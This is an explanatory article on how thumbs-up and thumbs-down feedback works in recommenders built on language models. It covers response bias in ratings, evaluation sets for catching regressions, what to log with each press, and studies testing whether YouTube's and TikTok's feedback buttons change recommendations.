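# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in recommendations made by language models, and the evaluation sets that catch regressions

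## How a language model makes recommendations, and where ratings and tests come in

A recommender system, or recommender, is a program that picks and orders items for a person, such as songs for a playlist, products on a shop's front page, or posts in a feed. Elaine Rich built the first one, Grundy, in 1979. It asked people questions, sorted them into types by their answers, and suggested books to suit each type. Most later recommenders have used records of what people chose or rated. Collaborative filtering suggests what people with similar records liked, while content-based filtering suggests items similar to those a person already liked. Recommenders began using ratings early. Pandora, an internet radio service, describes songs by about 450 attributes, and when a listener disliked a song, the service gave some of that song's attributes less weight on the listener's station.

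In the last few years, researchers and companies have been building large language models into recommenders. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives (its prompt). It can choose from a list of articles if the prompt contains the list and an instruction to choose. *EchoTrace* (2026), which includes a systematic review of the field, found 116 studies of such systems in leading venues between 2023 and May 2026.

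### From millions of items to a short list

Running a service's best model on millions of items each time somebody opens the app would take too much computation, so the service narrows them down in stages. Fast, rough searches first gather a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, such as new posts from accounts the person follows or products like the last one she bought. A model that needs more computation then scores each candidate. It usually makes several predictions, such as the chances of a click and a purchase, and a formula combines them into one number. The service sorts the candidates by that number, adjusts the list so that five versions of one story don't appear together, and displays the top results.

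Engineers call the gathering step retrieval and the late adjustment re-ranking. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026), which describes pipelines of this kind in industry, adds a step called pre-ranking, a round of scoring that uses little computation and shrinks the pool before a more demanding round. Teams have traditionally trained each stage separately, as *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Later stages cannot recover an item that retrieval misses, and a tester who sees only the finished list cannot tell which stage lost it.

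### Where the language model sits

A language model can be used at nearly any of these points. In the lightest use, it turns a person's history into a short profile in plain words ("follows local politics, skips match reports, reads long pieces at weekends"), which the ordinary scoring model takes as one more input. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) calls this the language model as enhancer. This approach helps particularly with new users and new items, according to *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), because a language model can work from what an item is about when nobody has clicked on it yet.

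Another common job for a language model is to reorder candidates. An earlier stage gives the model a pool of candidates and the person's history, and the model ranks the candidates. This is attractive because the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests language models in this role without assuming that one should run the whole pipeline.

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to recommend films. Using a public collection of film ratings, they gave the model the films that a person had watched and rated, along with a list of 100 candidates that included the film the person watched next at a random position. They trained the model to produce that film. Because a language model's output is a set of probabilities over possible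 continuations, the researchers could rank the films by the probability the model gave each one.

A model can also generate recommendations directly, writing titles or item numbers without being given a list to choose from. This removes several stages of the pipeline, but it also lets the model name an item that isn't in the catalogue. Alternatively, the model may only write the explanation that goes with an item. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) limits the model to that job and prevents the training of the explanations from affecting the ranking. The explanations may still affect the ratings, since a person who presses thumbs-up on a well-explained item may be approving of the explanation.

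Two designs from 2026 use a language model to choose the pipeline's settings. In MARS, a small language model writes a configuration for each user that sets how many candidates to take from each source, which scoring model to use and how to weight its predictions. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a related system that ranks items on the home page of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Both systems run the language model in the background and store its output, so users don't wait for it when a page loads.

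### A morning briefing with ten cards

The running example is an invented service that sends each reader a morning briefing. Overnight, it gathers a few hundred candidate items for a reader, mostly news stories, with some events and notices from accounts she has connected. It puts them into a prompt with a short profile of her and a page of instructions that is the same for every reader. A language model picks ten items, orders them and writes a line on why it chose each one. In the morning she sees ten cards, each with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. On each card, she can press one button or neither.

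A thumb is a deliberate judgement on one item that the service showed. Researchers call such judgements explicit feedback, which also includes written comments. Implicit feedback is a preference that the service infers from behaviour, such as the reader opening the card about rail fares and staying on it for four minutes. The two can disagree. In *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) imagine a shopper who buys a product many times but comments that it is slightly sweet for her taste. Her purchases alone would suggest that she was satisfied. The researchers value the comment for the reason it gives, which a thumb alone doesn't provide.

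Real products come close to this example. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Daily Brief, a morning digest that Gemini models compile from a person's email, calendar and other connected apps. Users can steer it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Li's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026) reported that Google had dropped its initial requirement of a paid subscription for users in the United States.

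### Once round the loop

The feedback loop begins when the ten cards appear. The service logs which cards each reader saw, their positions, and which buttons she pressed. The ratings alone aren't enough, because readers can only rate cards they were shown.

Engineers use this log to build or update a preference model, which predicts how a person would judge an item. For example, it might estimate a 70 per cent chance that a particular reader would give a thumbs-up to a story about a new tram line. The model is useful for items without ratings. The briefing shows ten items out of several hundred, so readers' own ratings can cover only a small part of what the service has to choose from.

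Next the engineers tune the recommender, which means changing it in response to feedback. Tuning ranges from rewording a prompt to retraining the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. The easiest way to tune is to add a sentence to the shared instructions. For example, if the preference model gives high scores to stories about a reader's own town, an engineer might add "Prefer local news."

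Before any reader sees the result, the engineer runs the old and new versions on an evaluation set, which is a stored collection of test cases, each with a rule for judging the output. One case might contain a reader's profile and her candidates from a past morning, including a notice that the airline had cancelled her flight that day. The output passes if the notice is among the ten cards. If the old version includes the notice and the new one leaves it out, the engineer has found a regression, which is something the system did well before a change and no longer does.

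This kind of testing, which uses stored data and no live users, is called offline evaluation. The film experiment was a simple example, with 100 candidates and one right answer, so a random guess had a one in 100 chance of being correct. The method is limited because it treats the film someone watched next as the right answer, when they might have been happier with another film on the list.

A version that passes the offline tests usually goes on to an A/B test, in which the service randomly gives users either the old version or the new one. The briefing might send the new version to one reader in twenty for a fortnight, then compare the two groups' thumbs, openings and cancelled subscriptions. Someone then decides whether to release the new version to everyone. The Taobao team built a replay environment that runs the existing ranking and the language model's ranking side by side through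 the same final stage, and kept the existing ranking as a fallback.

*From Sessions to Serving* (2026) reports both kinds of test on the recommender used on the website of the software company Autodesk. Offline, the team switched the inputs that came from a language model on and off and measured how well the system retrieved the right items. Online, it ran an A/B test of the new system against an older rule-based one and found statistically significant gains in engagement and product conversions. Because the A/B test compared whole systems, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language model. The paper leaves an online test of the language model's contribution to future work.

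Companies repeat this loop many times. *AutoLR* (2026) observes that as a recommender matures, expected gains shrink while the number of plausible ideas grows. It proposes letting software agents built on language models do the early work, from searching the literature to writing the code and running the offline evaluation. If that works, more candidate versions will reach the later tests, most of them offering very little, and the tests will have to be sensitive enough to tell a small gain from a small loss.

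### Why one edit reaches everyone

Feedback can lead to changes for one reader or for all of them. If a reader presses thumbs-down on a football card and the service writes "less football" into her profile, only her list changes. If an engineer notices many thumbs-down ratings on football and writes the same two words into the shared instructions, the prompt changes for every briefing from the next morning, including those for readers who turn to football first.

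Shared settings like these are normal. The *MARS Technical Report* describes pipelines in which engineers choose the candidate quotas, models and weights by hand, and the same choices apply to every user in a given context. MARS was designed to replace these shared choices with a configuration written for each person. But the same small model writes all the configurations, so a change to that model would still affect every user.

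The effects of a change are also hard to foresee. *MetaStrategy* gives two examples from shopping. An engineer may raise the weight on clicks and find that a separate rule about the top positions overrides the change, or may boost one type of content and find that the re-ranked list breaks a limit on how densely that type can appear. In the briefing, "Prefer local news" can remove a flight card, because there are only ten cards and each added local story displaces another.

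Replacing the language model is a larger change than editing its prompt, and a service that rents its model from another company does not always choose the date. In November 2026 OpenAI announced when it would retire GPT-5.6, a popular model in its ChatGPT assistant, while it was already rolling out the replacement, GPT-6.2. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that some users called the new model inferior. Their complaints do not establish that it is worse at any particular task. But switching models in a recommender likewise changes the system's behaviour for everyone who depends on the old model.

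Readers also can't rate an item that the recommender left out. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chat assistant can see it and object, but a reader whose briefing omits the notice of her cancelled flight sees ten reasonable cards and has no card for the notice to mark thumbs-down. She may even give the car park story a thumbs-up. The stored case from last March includes the notice among its candidates, so the engineer can use it to find the omission before releasing the new version.

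## What a thumb measures, and how it is collected

A thumbs-up on the car park story records that a reader saw the card and chose to press a button, but not why. She may have enjoyed the story, found it useful because she parks there every day, or believed it and thought it deserved attention. She may also want more local news, or have liked the language model's explanation of its choice. A thumbs-down can come from the opposite of any of these, or it can be a complaint about timing, for example when a match result reaches her before she has watched the recording.

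These judgements usually agree, so one button can represent them all. But they differ on some cards, and those are often the important ones.

### One button, several questions

Suppose the briefing includes an accurate report that a medicine the reader takes has a newly discovered side effect. It is the most useful card on the page, and she believes it, but she hates reading it and doesn't want five more like it tomorrow. If she presses thumbs-down and the engineers treat every thumbs-down as a request for less of a topic, the service may hold back the next warning about her medicine. If they treat it as a judgment of quality, they will mark down a sound article. Another reader on the same medicine might press thumbs-up because she is glad to know. The two readers agree about the article but press opposite buttons because they are answering different questions.

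A thumb is ambiguous in another way when the briefing recommends a good article that she has already read. On Thursday it offers her a long piece about rail fares that she finished on Tuesday. She could honestly press thumbs-up because the article is good, or thumbs-down because she has already read it. The right response is to stop offering her things she has read, without changing how the service treats her interest in rail fares. An engineer couldn't work that out from the press alone, but could from her reading history, if the service kept one.

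It is even harder to tell from a thumb whether a story is true. A supporter who gives a thumbs-up to a rumour about her club's new striker may believe it or only hope it is true, and neither makes the rumour more likely to be true. An engineer who wants to know whether the briefing's stories are accurate has to check them.

The "Show more" and "Show less" buttons that Facebook added to posts in October 2022 have the same ambiguity. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. The person may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. The same article describes people who like a post and then ask to see less of it, perhaps because they have had enough of that kind of thing. The company later renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested",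 according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), a slight shift from describing what the feed should do next to describing how the person feels about the post.

People can also disagree about what a button refers to, as Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. The researchers, from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and the online marketplace eBay, catalogued how 32 products with generative AI features ask for feedback and had 24 eBay specialists assess 12 of them. They then watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers try a prototype feedback form. Even when a feature produced a single item, these testers disagreed about whether the thumbs rated that item or the whole feature. When a feature returned text with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs rated only the listings, some thought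 they rated the text as well, and others thought they rated everything the feature did. Because there were only 13 testers, all imagining a problem rather than having one, the test can show that this misunderstanding exists but not how common it is.

The morning briefing avoids part of this confusion because each card has its own buttons, but the article and the model's explanation of it still share one pair. A second pair would let users rate the two separately. The eBay specialists worried, though, that several sets of buttons in one response would leave users unsure what each was for and take more of their time.

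A label can clarify what readers are being asked. "More like this" is about tomorrow's briefing, while "Was this useful?" is about today's card. Without a label, each reader decides for herself what question she is answering. But Frik and colleagues caution that words such as "Like" and "Helpful" may lead people to think about taste or usefulness and overlook problems such as bias. The team behind the briefing therefore has to decide what it most wants to find out before it writes the label.

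Some complaints may never be recorded as a thumbs-down. When the eBay researchers gave testers a scenario that seemed serious, such as a potentially harmful response, some of them skipped the thumbs and looked in menus for a way to report it, especially if they thought the thumbs were a simple vote. A low thumbs-down count is therefore weak evidence that nothing serious has gone wrong.

### Who presses, and on which cards

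A thumb press is hard to interpret, and most cards don't get one. The cards that do are not a fair sample.

Suppose readers see 1,000 cards, like 700 and dislike 300. They give a thumbs-up to 2 per cent of the cards they like and a thumbs-down to 10 per cent of the cards they dislike, because annoyed people are more likely to respond than contented ones. That makes 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. An engineer who divides the thumbs-up by the total number of ratings will get an approval rate of 32 per cent, when the true rate is 70 per cent. This distortion is called response bias, and it occurs because the people who rate, and the items they rate, differ from the rest.

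A designer then makes the thumbs-up button easier to see, and readers press it twice as often on the cards they like. Apparent approval rises to 48 per cent, although the briefing hasn't changed. In the last row of the table, the briefing gets worse at the same time as the button changes, and readers like only 600 of the 1,000 cards.

| | Cards liked | Cards disliked | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Apparent approval | True approval |
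|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old button | 700 | 300 | 14 | 30 | 32% | 70% |
| New button | 700 | 300 | 28 | 30 | 48% | 70% |
| New button, worse briefing | 600 | 400 | 24 | 40 | 38% | 60% |

A team that compared only the first and last rows of apparent approval would see a six-point rise and might mistake a regression for an improvement.

The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let *p* be the share of cards that readers like, *u* the chance that they press thumbs-up on a card they like, and *d* the chance that they press thumbs-down on a card they dislike. If nobody presses the wrong button, then

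apparent approval = *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

Readers like seven cards for every three they dislike, so the true odds of approval are 7 to 3. The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by *u*/*d*, the ratio of the two pressing rates. In the example this ratio is one fifth, which gives observed odds of 14 to 30. Only the ratio matters. If a redesign doubled both rates, the service would collect 88 presses instead of 44, but apparent approval would stay at 32 per cent. Collecting more presses reduces the random error in the estimate but not its bias.

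The formula also implies that apparent approval rises and falls with true approval as long as *u*/*d* stays constant. With the old button, a drop in true approval from 70 to 60 per cent would appear as a drop from 32 to 23 per cent. Teams can therefore learn something from a trend even when the level is badly wrong, provided that nothing has changed the way people press.

A product's apparent approval depends partly on how it asks for feedback. Frik and colleagues found that products almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some products asked for both on their websites but only for negative feedback on phones. If the users of such a product moved from the website to the phone, its apparent approval would fall even if the model's output stayed the same. The position of the buttons also affects whether people notice them.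 All 13 testers noticed thumbs below a piece of AI output, but some missed thumbs placed over an image.

The example also ignores differences between readers. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which only a small percentage of users gave explicit feedback, and those users tended to be more expressive. The 44 presses in the first row might come from six readers, three of whom strongly dislike football. Counting readers as well as presses would reveal this, as would comparing the same readers before and after a change.

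A service can get closer to the true figure by choosing which cards to ask about. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, describes how Facebook began surveying people in 2019 with the question "Is this post worth your time?" and used the answers to help rank posts. If the briefing showed a similar question on a few randomly chosen cards, the engineers could compare the answers with the thumbs on those cards to estimate *u* and *d*. Some bias would remain because people can ignore a survey, but annoyed readers would no longer choose the sample.

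The sample may also be very small. Meta wrote in 2022 that a person might press "Show more" or "Show less" once a month while liking or commenting on posts every day, so the company had a few orders of magnitude less data from the buttons than from ordinary interactions. Heart reactions in the Meta AI assistant are also rare, though they correlate with continued use.

### Stars, thumbs and written comments

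Netflix collected ratings on a scale of one to five stars until 2017, when it replaced the stars with thumbs. The company reported that thumbs brought in three times as many ratings in its tests. It also complained that viewers tended to use stars as critics would, giving a worthy documentary five stars and a silly comedy three, and then watched the comedy. Netflix wanted to know what to show viewers next, and thumbs were a closer measure of that.

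The threefold rise is good evidence that thumbs are easier to give, but it doesn't show that each rating was more accurate. It also makes approval before and after the change hard to compare, because satisfied and dissatisfied viewers may not have responded equally to the new buttons. Thumbs also don't distinguish a film someone quite liked from one they loved. Netflix partly restored that distinction in 2022 by adding a double thumbs-up.

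The eBay testers mostly preferred thumbs as well. They were unsure what they were rating on a five-star scale, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". The case for thumbs is even stronger when someone is rating ten cards over breakfast, because the service would get fewer ratings if each one took more thought.

Few people write comments, but a comment can contain the reason, as with the shopper who kept buying a product that she found slightly too sweet. The most common compromise is a short list of reasons that appears after someone presses a thumb. Most of the eBay testers liked such lists, and several thought the company was more likely to act on feedback that combined a choice from the list with a few words of their own. Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight options, ending in "Other", with a box for free text underneath. They also recommend telling people plainly that they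 can choose more than one option, because most testers were unsure or assumed they couldn't.

For the briefing, a useful list would follow the distinctions that a bare thumb blurs:

- I've already read this
- I don't think this is true
- Enough about this topic for now
- Bad time to show me this
- The explanation is wrong
- Something important is missing
- Other

The reader with the health story might choose none of the first six options and type "glad to know, hope it's the last". "Something important is missing" makes sense only for the briefing as a whole, so it belongs at the bottom of the page and not on a card. It is the only option that could let readers report an item the recommender left out. The reader whose airline cancelled her flight can't choose it at breakfast, because she doesn't yet know about the cancellation, but she may well come back at noon. At eBay, testers were more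 interested in choices such as "Left out important info" than in the vague "Not what I was looking for".

The details should stay optional. If people think they have to explain a vote, some will close the form and the service will lose the vote too. The researchers argue that a vote without an explanation is still better than nothing. But optional details add a second response bias, because only some voters will explain their choice. Many products also ask for reasons only after a thumbs-down, so an engineer reading the comments will learn much more about what irritates people than about what they value.

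Some evidence suggests that detailed feedback is worth collecting. Frik and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues on a chat system that searched the internet. Feedback about particular parts of the system improved it more than feedback about the whole answer, and combining several kinds of feedback worked best. The result plausibly carries over to recommenders, which also have separate parts, such as retrieval, ranking and explanation, but the experiment did not test them.

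### What people do instead of pressing

People who don't press a thumb may still be giving feedback on purpose. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people about how they steer the feeds of apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. People often did ordinary things, such as clicking or scrolling, deliberately, because they expected the platform to use them as feedback. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, a category missing from the usual division into explicit and implicit feedback.

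The 34 people interviewed described six kinds of explicit feedback. The most common was marking a post "Not interested", which 21 people mentioned. Four used or followed hashtags, three reported posts or users, three had switched personalisation off, three had picked topics from a list and two had blocked somebody. They also described nine kinds of intentional implicit feedback. Twenty people deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 ran searches to change what the feed offered, 14 clicked on things to influence it, and 12 stopped using the app for a while or switched to another. A few lingered on a post, liked it, followed its author or refreshed the feed, and one tried talking, believing that the platform was monitoring speech. The researchers also listed 13 things people did without thinking about the algorithm.

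These numbers are counts of people who mentioned a behaviour, not of how often they did it. Twenty-five of the 34 participants were between 18 and 25, and the interviews took place between December 2022 and April 2023, before large language models had much to do with such feeds. The participants' reasons are more useful here than the counts. One swiped past posts instead of pressing "Not interested" because she thought that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it. Another swiped past posts because they seemed to be "facets of the real world" that did not deserve a mark against them. People like these deliberately withhold a thumbs-down, so an engineer cannot tell from its absence whether they want to see more.

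Others pressed "Not interested" on things they didn't dislike. One participant used it to clear out repetitive posts, hoping to see more unusual ones instead. Across the interviews, people used explicit feedback mainly to remove inappropriate posts and make the feed more relevant. When they wanted more variety, they more often used searches and other intentional implicit feedback. A preference model that learns only from thumbs could therefore miss the wish for variety. Several people also complained that "Not interested" worked slowly or had little effect, and one of them used it less as a result, so a service that responds poorly to feedback may get less of it.

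Li and colleagues class likes as implicit feedback because people may like a post simply out of appreciation. Only the service sees a thumb on a private briefing, so the thumb has no such social side and is a somewhat cleaner measurement than a like on a social feed.

Behaviour that people don't intend as feedback can be a poor guide to what they value, which is the main reason for having buttons. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers surveyed each person's values on a standard scale of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. They used the same scale to score posts in the person's "Following" feed, which shows accounts the person chose, and "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts that fitted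 them. The algorithm gives heavy weight to engagement, including replies, and people often reply to what makes them angry.

By comparing feeds with values from a survey, the study shows how far a feed built on behaviour can differ from what people say they care about, though it did not involve thumbs. A button lets the angry replier object, but it would not necessarily align the feed with her values, since she might give a thumbs-up to a post that insults her opponents.

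A system can also ask people for their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let people choose how much weight to give each value, then ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected their chosen values, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. These settings apply to every post, including those nobody has rated, but they give little information about whether a person wants to see a particular post. A reader who puts kindness first may still have no interest in a post about a charity car wash.

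### Asking at the moment of use

People know best why they pressed a button immediately after pressing it. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that make use of this, which Postoria's guide for marketers, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), summarises. When people press "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may now ask a follow-up question, and they can describe what they want in their own words. If someone rejects a post about a cousin's convertible, for example, Facebook could ask whether they want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer about cars. Large language models help interpret the answer, alongside older signals such as what people watch and engage with.

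The same announcement introduced Your Algorithm, which covers Facebook's main feed and its short videos, Reels. It lists topics that Facebook has inferred from a person's activity in the app, and the person can add or remove topics. People can also type a request, and MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) led with this option. According to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026), the system gives a newly added topic extra weight for a limited period. Meta's announcement gave no formula for weighing typed requests against viewing and other behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how much a request counts.

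Anyone who later analyses the presses needs a record of when the temporary boost was in force. A person who adds "gardening" will see an unusual number of gardening posts for a while, and may press "Not interested" on one because they have seen too many. Without that record, the press would look like a loss of interest in gardening.

Pressing a thumb also differs from editing a list of topics because it rates one item on one day rather than a subject in general. Someone can want news about her employer and still find this morning's article about it thin. A service with both controls should keep the two kinds of feedback separate, even if it eventually combines them to rank items.

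OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT Pulse, which is close to the invented briefing. Pulse launched in September 2025 as a preview for subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive individual plan. It did research overnight and presented the results the next morning as a set of cards. Users could give a card a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, type a request for the next day's research, and review or delete their past feedback. Unlike a thumb, a written request let them ask for something that no card had offered.

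### What to store with each press

An engineer can learn little from a thumb press without a record of its circumstances. Suppose a log shows that at 7.42 one morning a reader pressed thumbs-down on the fourth of ten cards, a story about a new tram line. The log also contains the headline and explanation as they appeared on the card, the versions of the shared prompt and the language model, and a list of the other nine cards, two of which were also about the tram line. The engineer can see that the reader had probably seen enough about trams by the fourth card. From the item and the thumb alone, he would have concluded that she wasn't interested in trams.

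The position matters because a reader who stops after five of ten cards has not judged the rest, so the service should also record which cards came into view. The prompt and model versions let the engineer match each press to the version that produced the card, so that thumbs from an old model don't count for or against its replacement. The exact text matters because a language model may explain the same article differently to two readers, and one of the explanations may be wrong.

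The log should also include the cards without presses, which are the other 956 in the example. Without them, nobody could notice that the thumbs-up rate had doubled overnight. If the log also recorded the button's design and whether the reader pressed unprompted or in answer to a question, the engineer could trace the jump from 32 to 48 per cent to the designer's change. Storing the candidates that the model passed over also helps, because they are the only record of what the reader might have preferred.

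Frik and colleagues found many products in which users could not edit or withdraw feedback they had sent by accident. They recommend letting users withdraw feedback for at least five to ten seconds, and filling in the thumb to show that the press has registered. For the briefing, the log should distinguish a withdrawn thumb from one never given, because a reader who withdraws a thumbs-down may have misread the headline, and enough such cases would point to a problem with the headlines.

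A log this full contains more than most people expect. In most of the products that the eBay researchers examined, nothing indicated what would happen to feedback, who would see it or what other data would go with it. In some, a privacy notice appeared only after the service had received the vote. Many of the 13 testers assumed that the company would receive the AI's output and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned data they hadn't entered themselves, such as their location or purchase history. In the briefing, a record of the other nine cards could include a notice from the reader's bank or doctor, which she would share with the service by voting on a card about a tram line. The service can reduce this exposure by storing a reference to each private card instead of its text, and by deleting the link to the reader once the engineers no longer need it, though this makes it harder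 for them to find out why she voted as she did.

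## Whether pressing the button changes what is shown

A reader presses thumbs-down on a football card at the start of May, and by the end of June her briefing contains half as much football. The season ended in between, and everyone's briefing now has less football, so the drop alone doesn't show that the button works.

What she wants to know is the briefing's responsiveness: how much later recommendations change because of a piece of feedback, compared with what the service would have shown without it. Nobody can watch the same reader both press the button and leave it alone, so researchers need a control, such as similar readers whose presses had no effect, or a copy of her account that gave no feedback. Let *s*₁ be the share of unwanted items after the feedback, and *s*₀ the share over the same period in the control. Then

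responsiveness = 1 − *s*₁/*s*₀.

Suppose football fell from 20 per cent of a reader's cards to 10 after she pressed thumbs-down, while for readers whose thumbs-down the service deliberately discarded it fell from 20 per cent to 12. In a before-and-after comparison, the button appears to have cut football by 50 per cent, but responsiveness is only 1 − 10/12, or about 17 per cent. The comparison can mislead her even when the season isn't ending, because people tend to press thumbs-down after an unusually bad morning, and the next morning would probably have been better anyway.

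A service can mishandle a thumbs-down in three ways. It can ignore the press and keep showing, for example, as much football as before. It can respond for a fortnight and then drift back towards its old recommendations. Or it can remove too much, so that a reader who was tired of one club's transfer rumours also loses the cycling stories she reads every day. Checking the next morning's cards would reveal a press that had no effect, but only a later check would catch an effect that wore off. Neither check would reveal the missing cycling stories unless someone also counted the items the reader wanted to keep.

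### Presses that change nothing

The clearest sign that a system has ignored a press is that it shows the same item again. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Of 7,601 people who had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once, about 8 per cent later saw a video they had already rejected. Watch time would have been little help in preventing this, because people watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they rejected it.

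A recommender built on a language model can ignore dislikes because developers typically delete disliked items from a person's history before the model reads it, according to *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025). A model that receives only the films someone enjoyed can't distinguish a film she hated from one she has never come across. The researchers trained a language model on film and book ratings in four ways, keeping or removing the disliked items and showing or hiding the ratings. It did best with both the disliked items and the ratings.

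### Two verdicts on YouTube

The best-known outside test of such buttons is now four years old. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, which came out in September 2022, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, randomly varied what the button did. As Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains, for some volunteers it sent YouTube a "Don't recommend channel" message, and for others a "Dislike", a "Not interested" or a request to remove the video from their watch history. For a control group it sent nothing. (A further group never saw the button.)

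In just under seven months, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. The researchers paired each rejected video with YouTube's later recommendations to the same person, and counted a recommendation as bad if the two videos were too similar. One volunteer rejected a list of scary twist endings in films and later got a list of scary opening scenes. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest.

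Fortune (2022) reported that, compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removal from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate of bad recommendations in the control group at about 2.3 per cent. If "Not interested" cut that rate by 11 per cent, a person would see about 20 bad recommendations in a thousand instead of 23, a difference few people would notice. Bad recommendations also became rarer in general as the weeks passed, so a volunteer who compared her own feed before and after pressing the button would have credited the button with that decline too.

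YouTube rejected Mozilla's method. Its spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, said the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work". According to Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, she added that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Her objection to the outcome measure is partly fair, since someone who rejects one video about a war may still want news about it. Mozilla concedes that a single press need not suppress a whole topic.

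The objection has less force against the findings on channels. InfoDocket's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022) reports that Hernandez also said viewers could block a channel from their recommendations, which Mozilla could check directly. In the control group, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1 per cent, which is a large drop but not a complete block. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some volunteers had returned to the channel through a search, though it thought this unlikely to explain every case.

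Tubefilter (2022) gave two other reasons for doubt: the volunteers had chosen to install the extension, and Firefox competes with Google's own browser. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the buttons among these volunteers, but they may still differ from YouTube's wider audience.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, judged "Not interested" much more favorably. They ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022, weeks after Mozilla stopped collecting data. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeated a single strategy 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" on a homepage recommendation from that topic. They recorded the top ten recommendations before and after.

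| Action | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Change in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | −45% |
| Not interested | 11% | −88% |
| Nothing | comparison group | +32% |

The right-hand column compares each account with its own past, so the last row, for accounts that only refreshed the homepage, provides a baseline. Those accounts ended with somewhat more of the topic, although the rise was not statistically significant. At the end, the topic filled 34 per cent of their homepages on average, against 3.5 per cent for the accounts that had pressed "Not interested". By the formula above, responsiveness was about 90 per cent.

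Much of the gap between the two verdicts comes from what the researchers tested. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each on average, over weeks or months, and could keep watching similar videos. The automated accounts pressed the button up to 40 times within a few hours and watched nothing else on the topic. Liu and colleagues' figures also cover only the homepage, while Mozilla's include the recommendations shown beside a video. In the automated study, no strategy significantly changed the recommendations beside a video, and Mozilla also found these harder to change. YouTube probably bases them mostly on the video that is playing.

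The difference in how the two studies rank the buttons is harder to explain. In the automated study, "Don't recommend channel" removed the rejected channels but left other channels on the same topic, which would explain its middling score on a measure of topics. Yet Mozilla found that the same button worked best even when counting only videos from other channels. The evidence supports pressing "Not interested" repeatedly to clear a topic from the homepage, but it doesn't show which button works best for someone who presses only once.

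Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults and found that about 44 per cent did not know about "Not interested", the button that worked best.

### Copied accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used a more closely matched control on TikTok, whose home screen is a feed of short videos called For You. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched and skipped videos, then replayed those data from new accounts, or clones. Each clone started with the same viewing history, so the researchers could have one press "Not interested" and another just skip. To check the method, they fetched the next 200 videos for a cooking-focused account and four clones, without watching any. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and considerably more than those of new accounts without the replayed data.

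Earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, which is a risky way to test buttons. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that likes and follows made through the website were missing from most of its test accounts afterwards, while actions in the mobile app registered normally. Kaplan and colleagues instead ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones.

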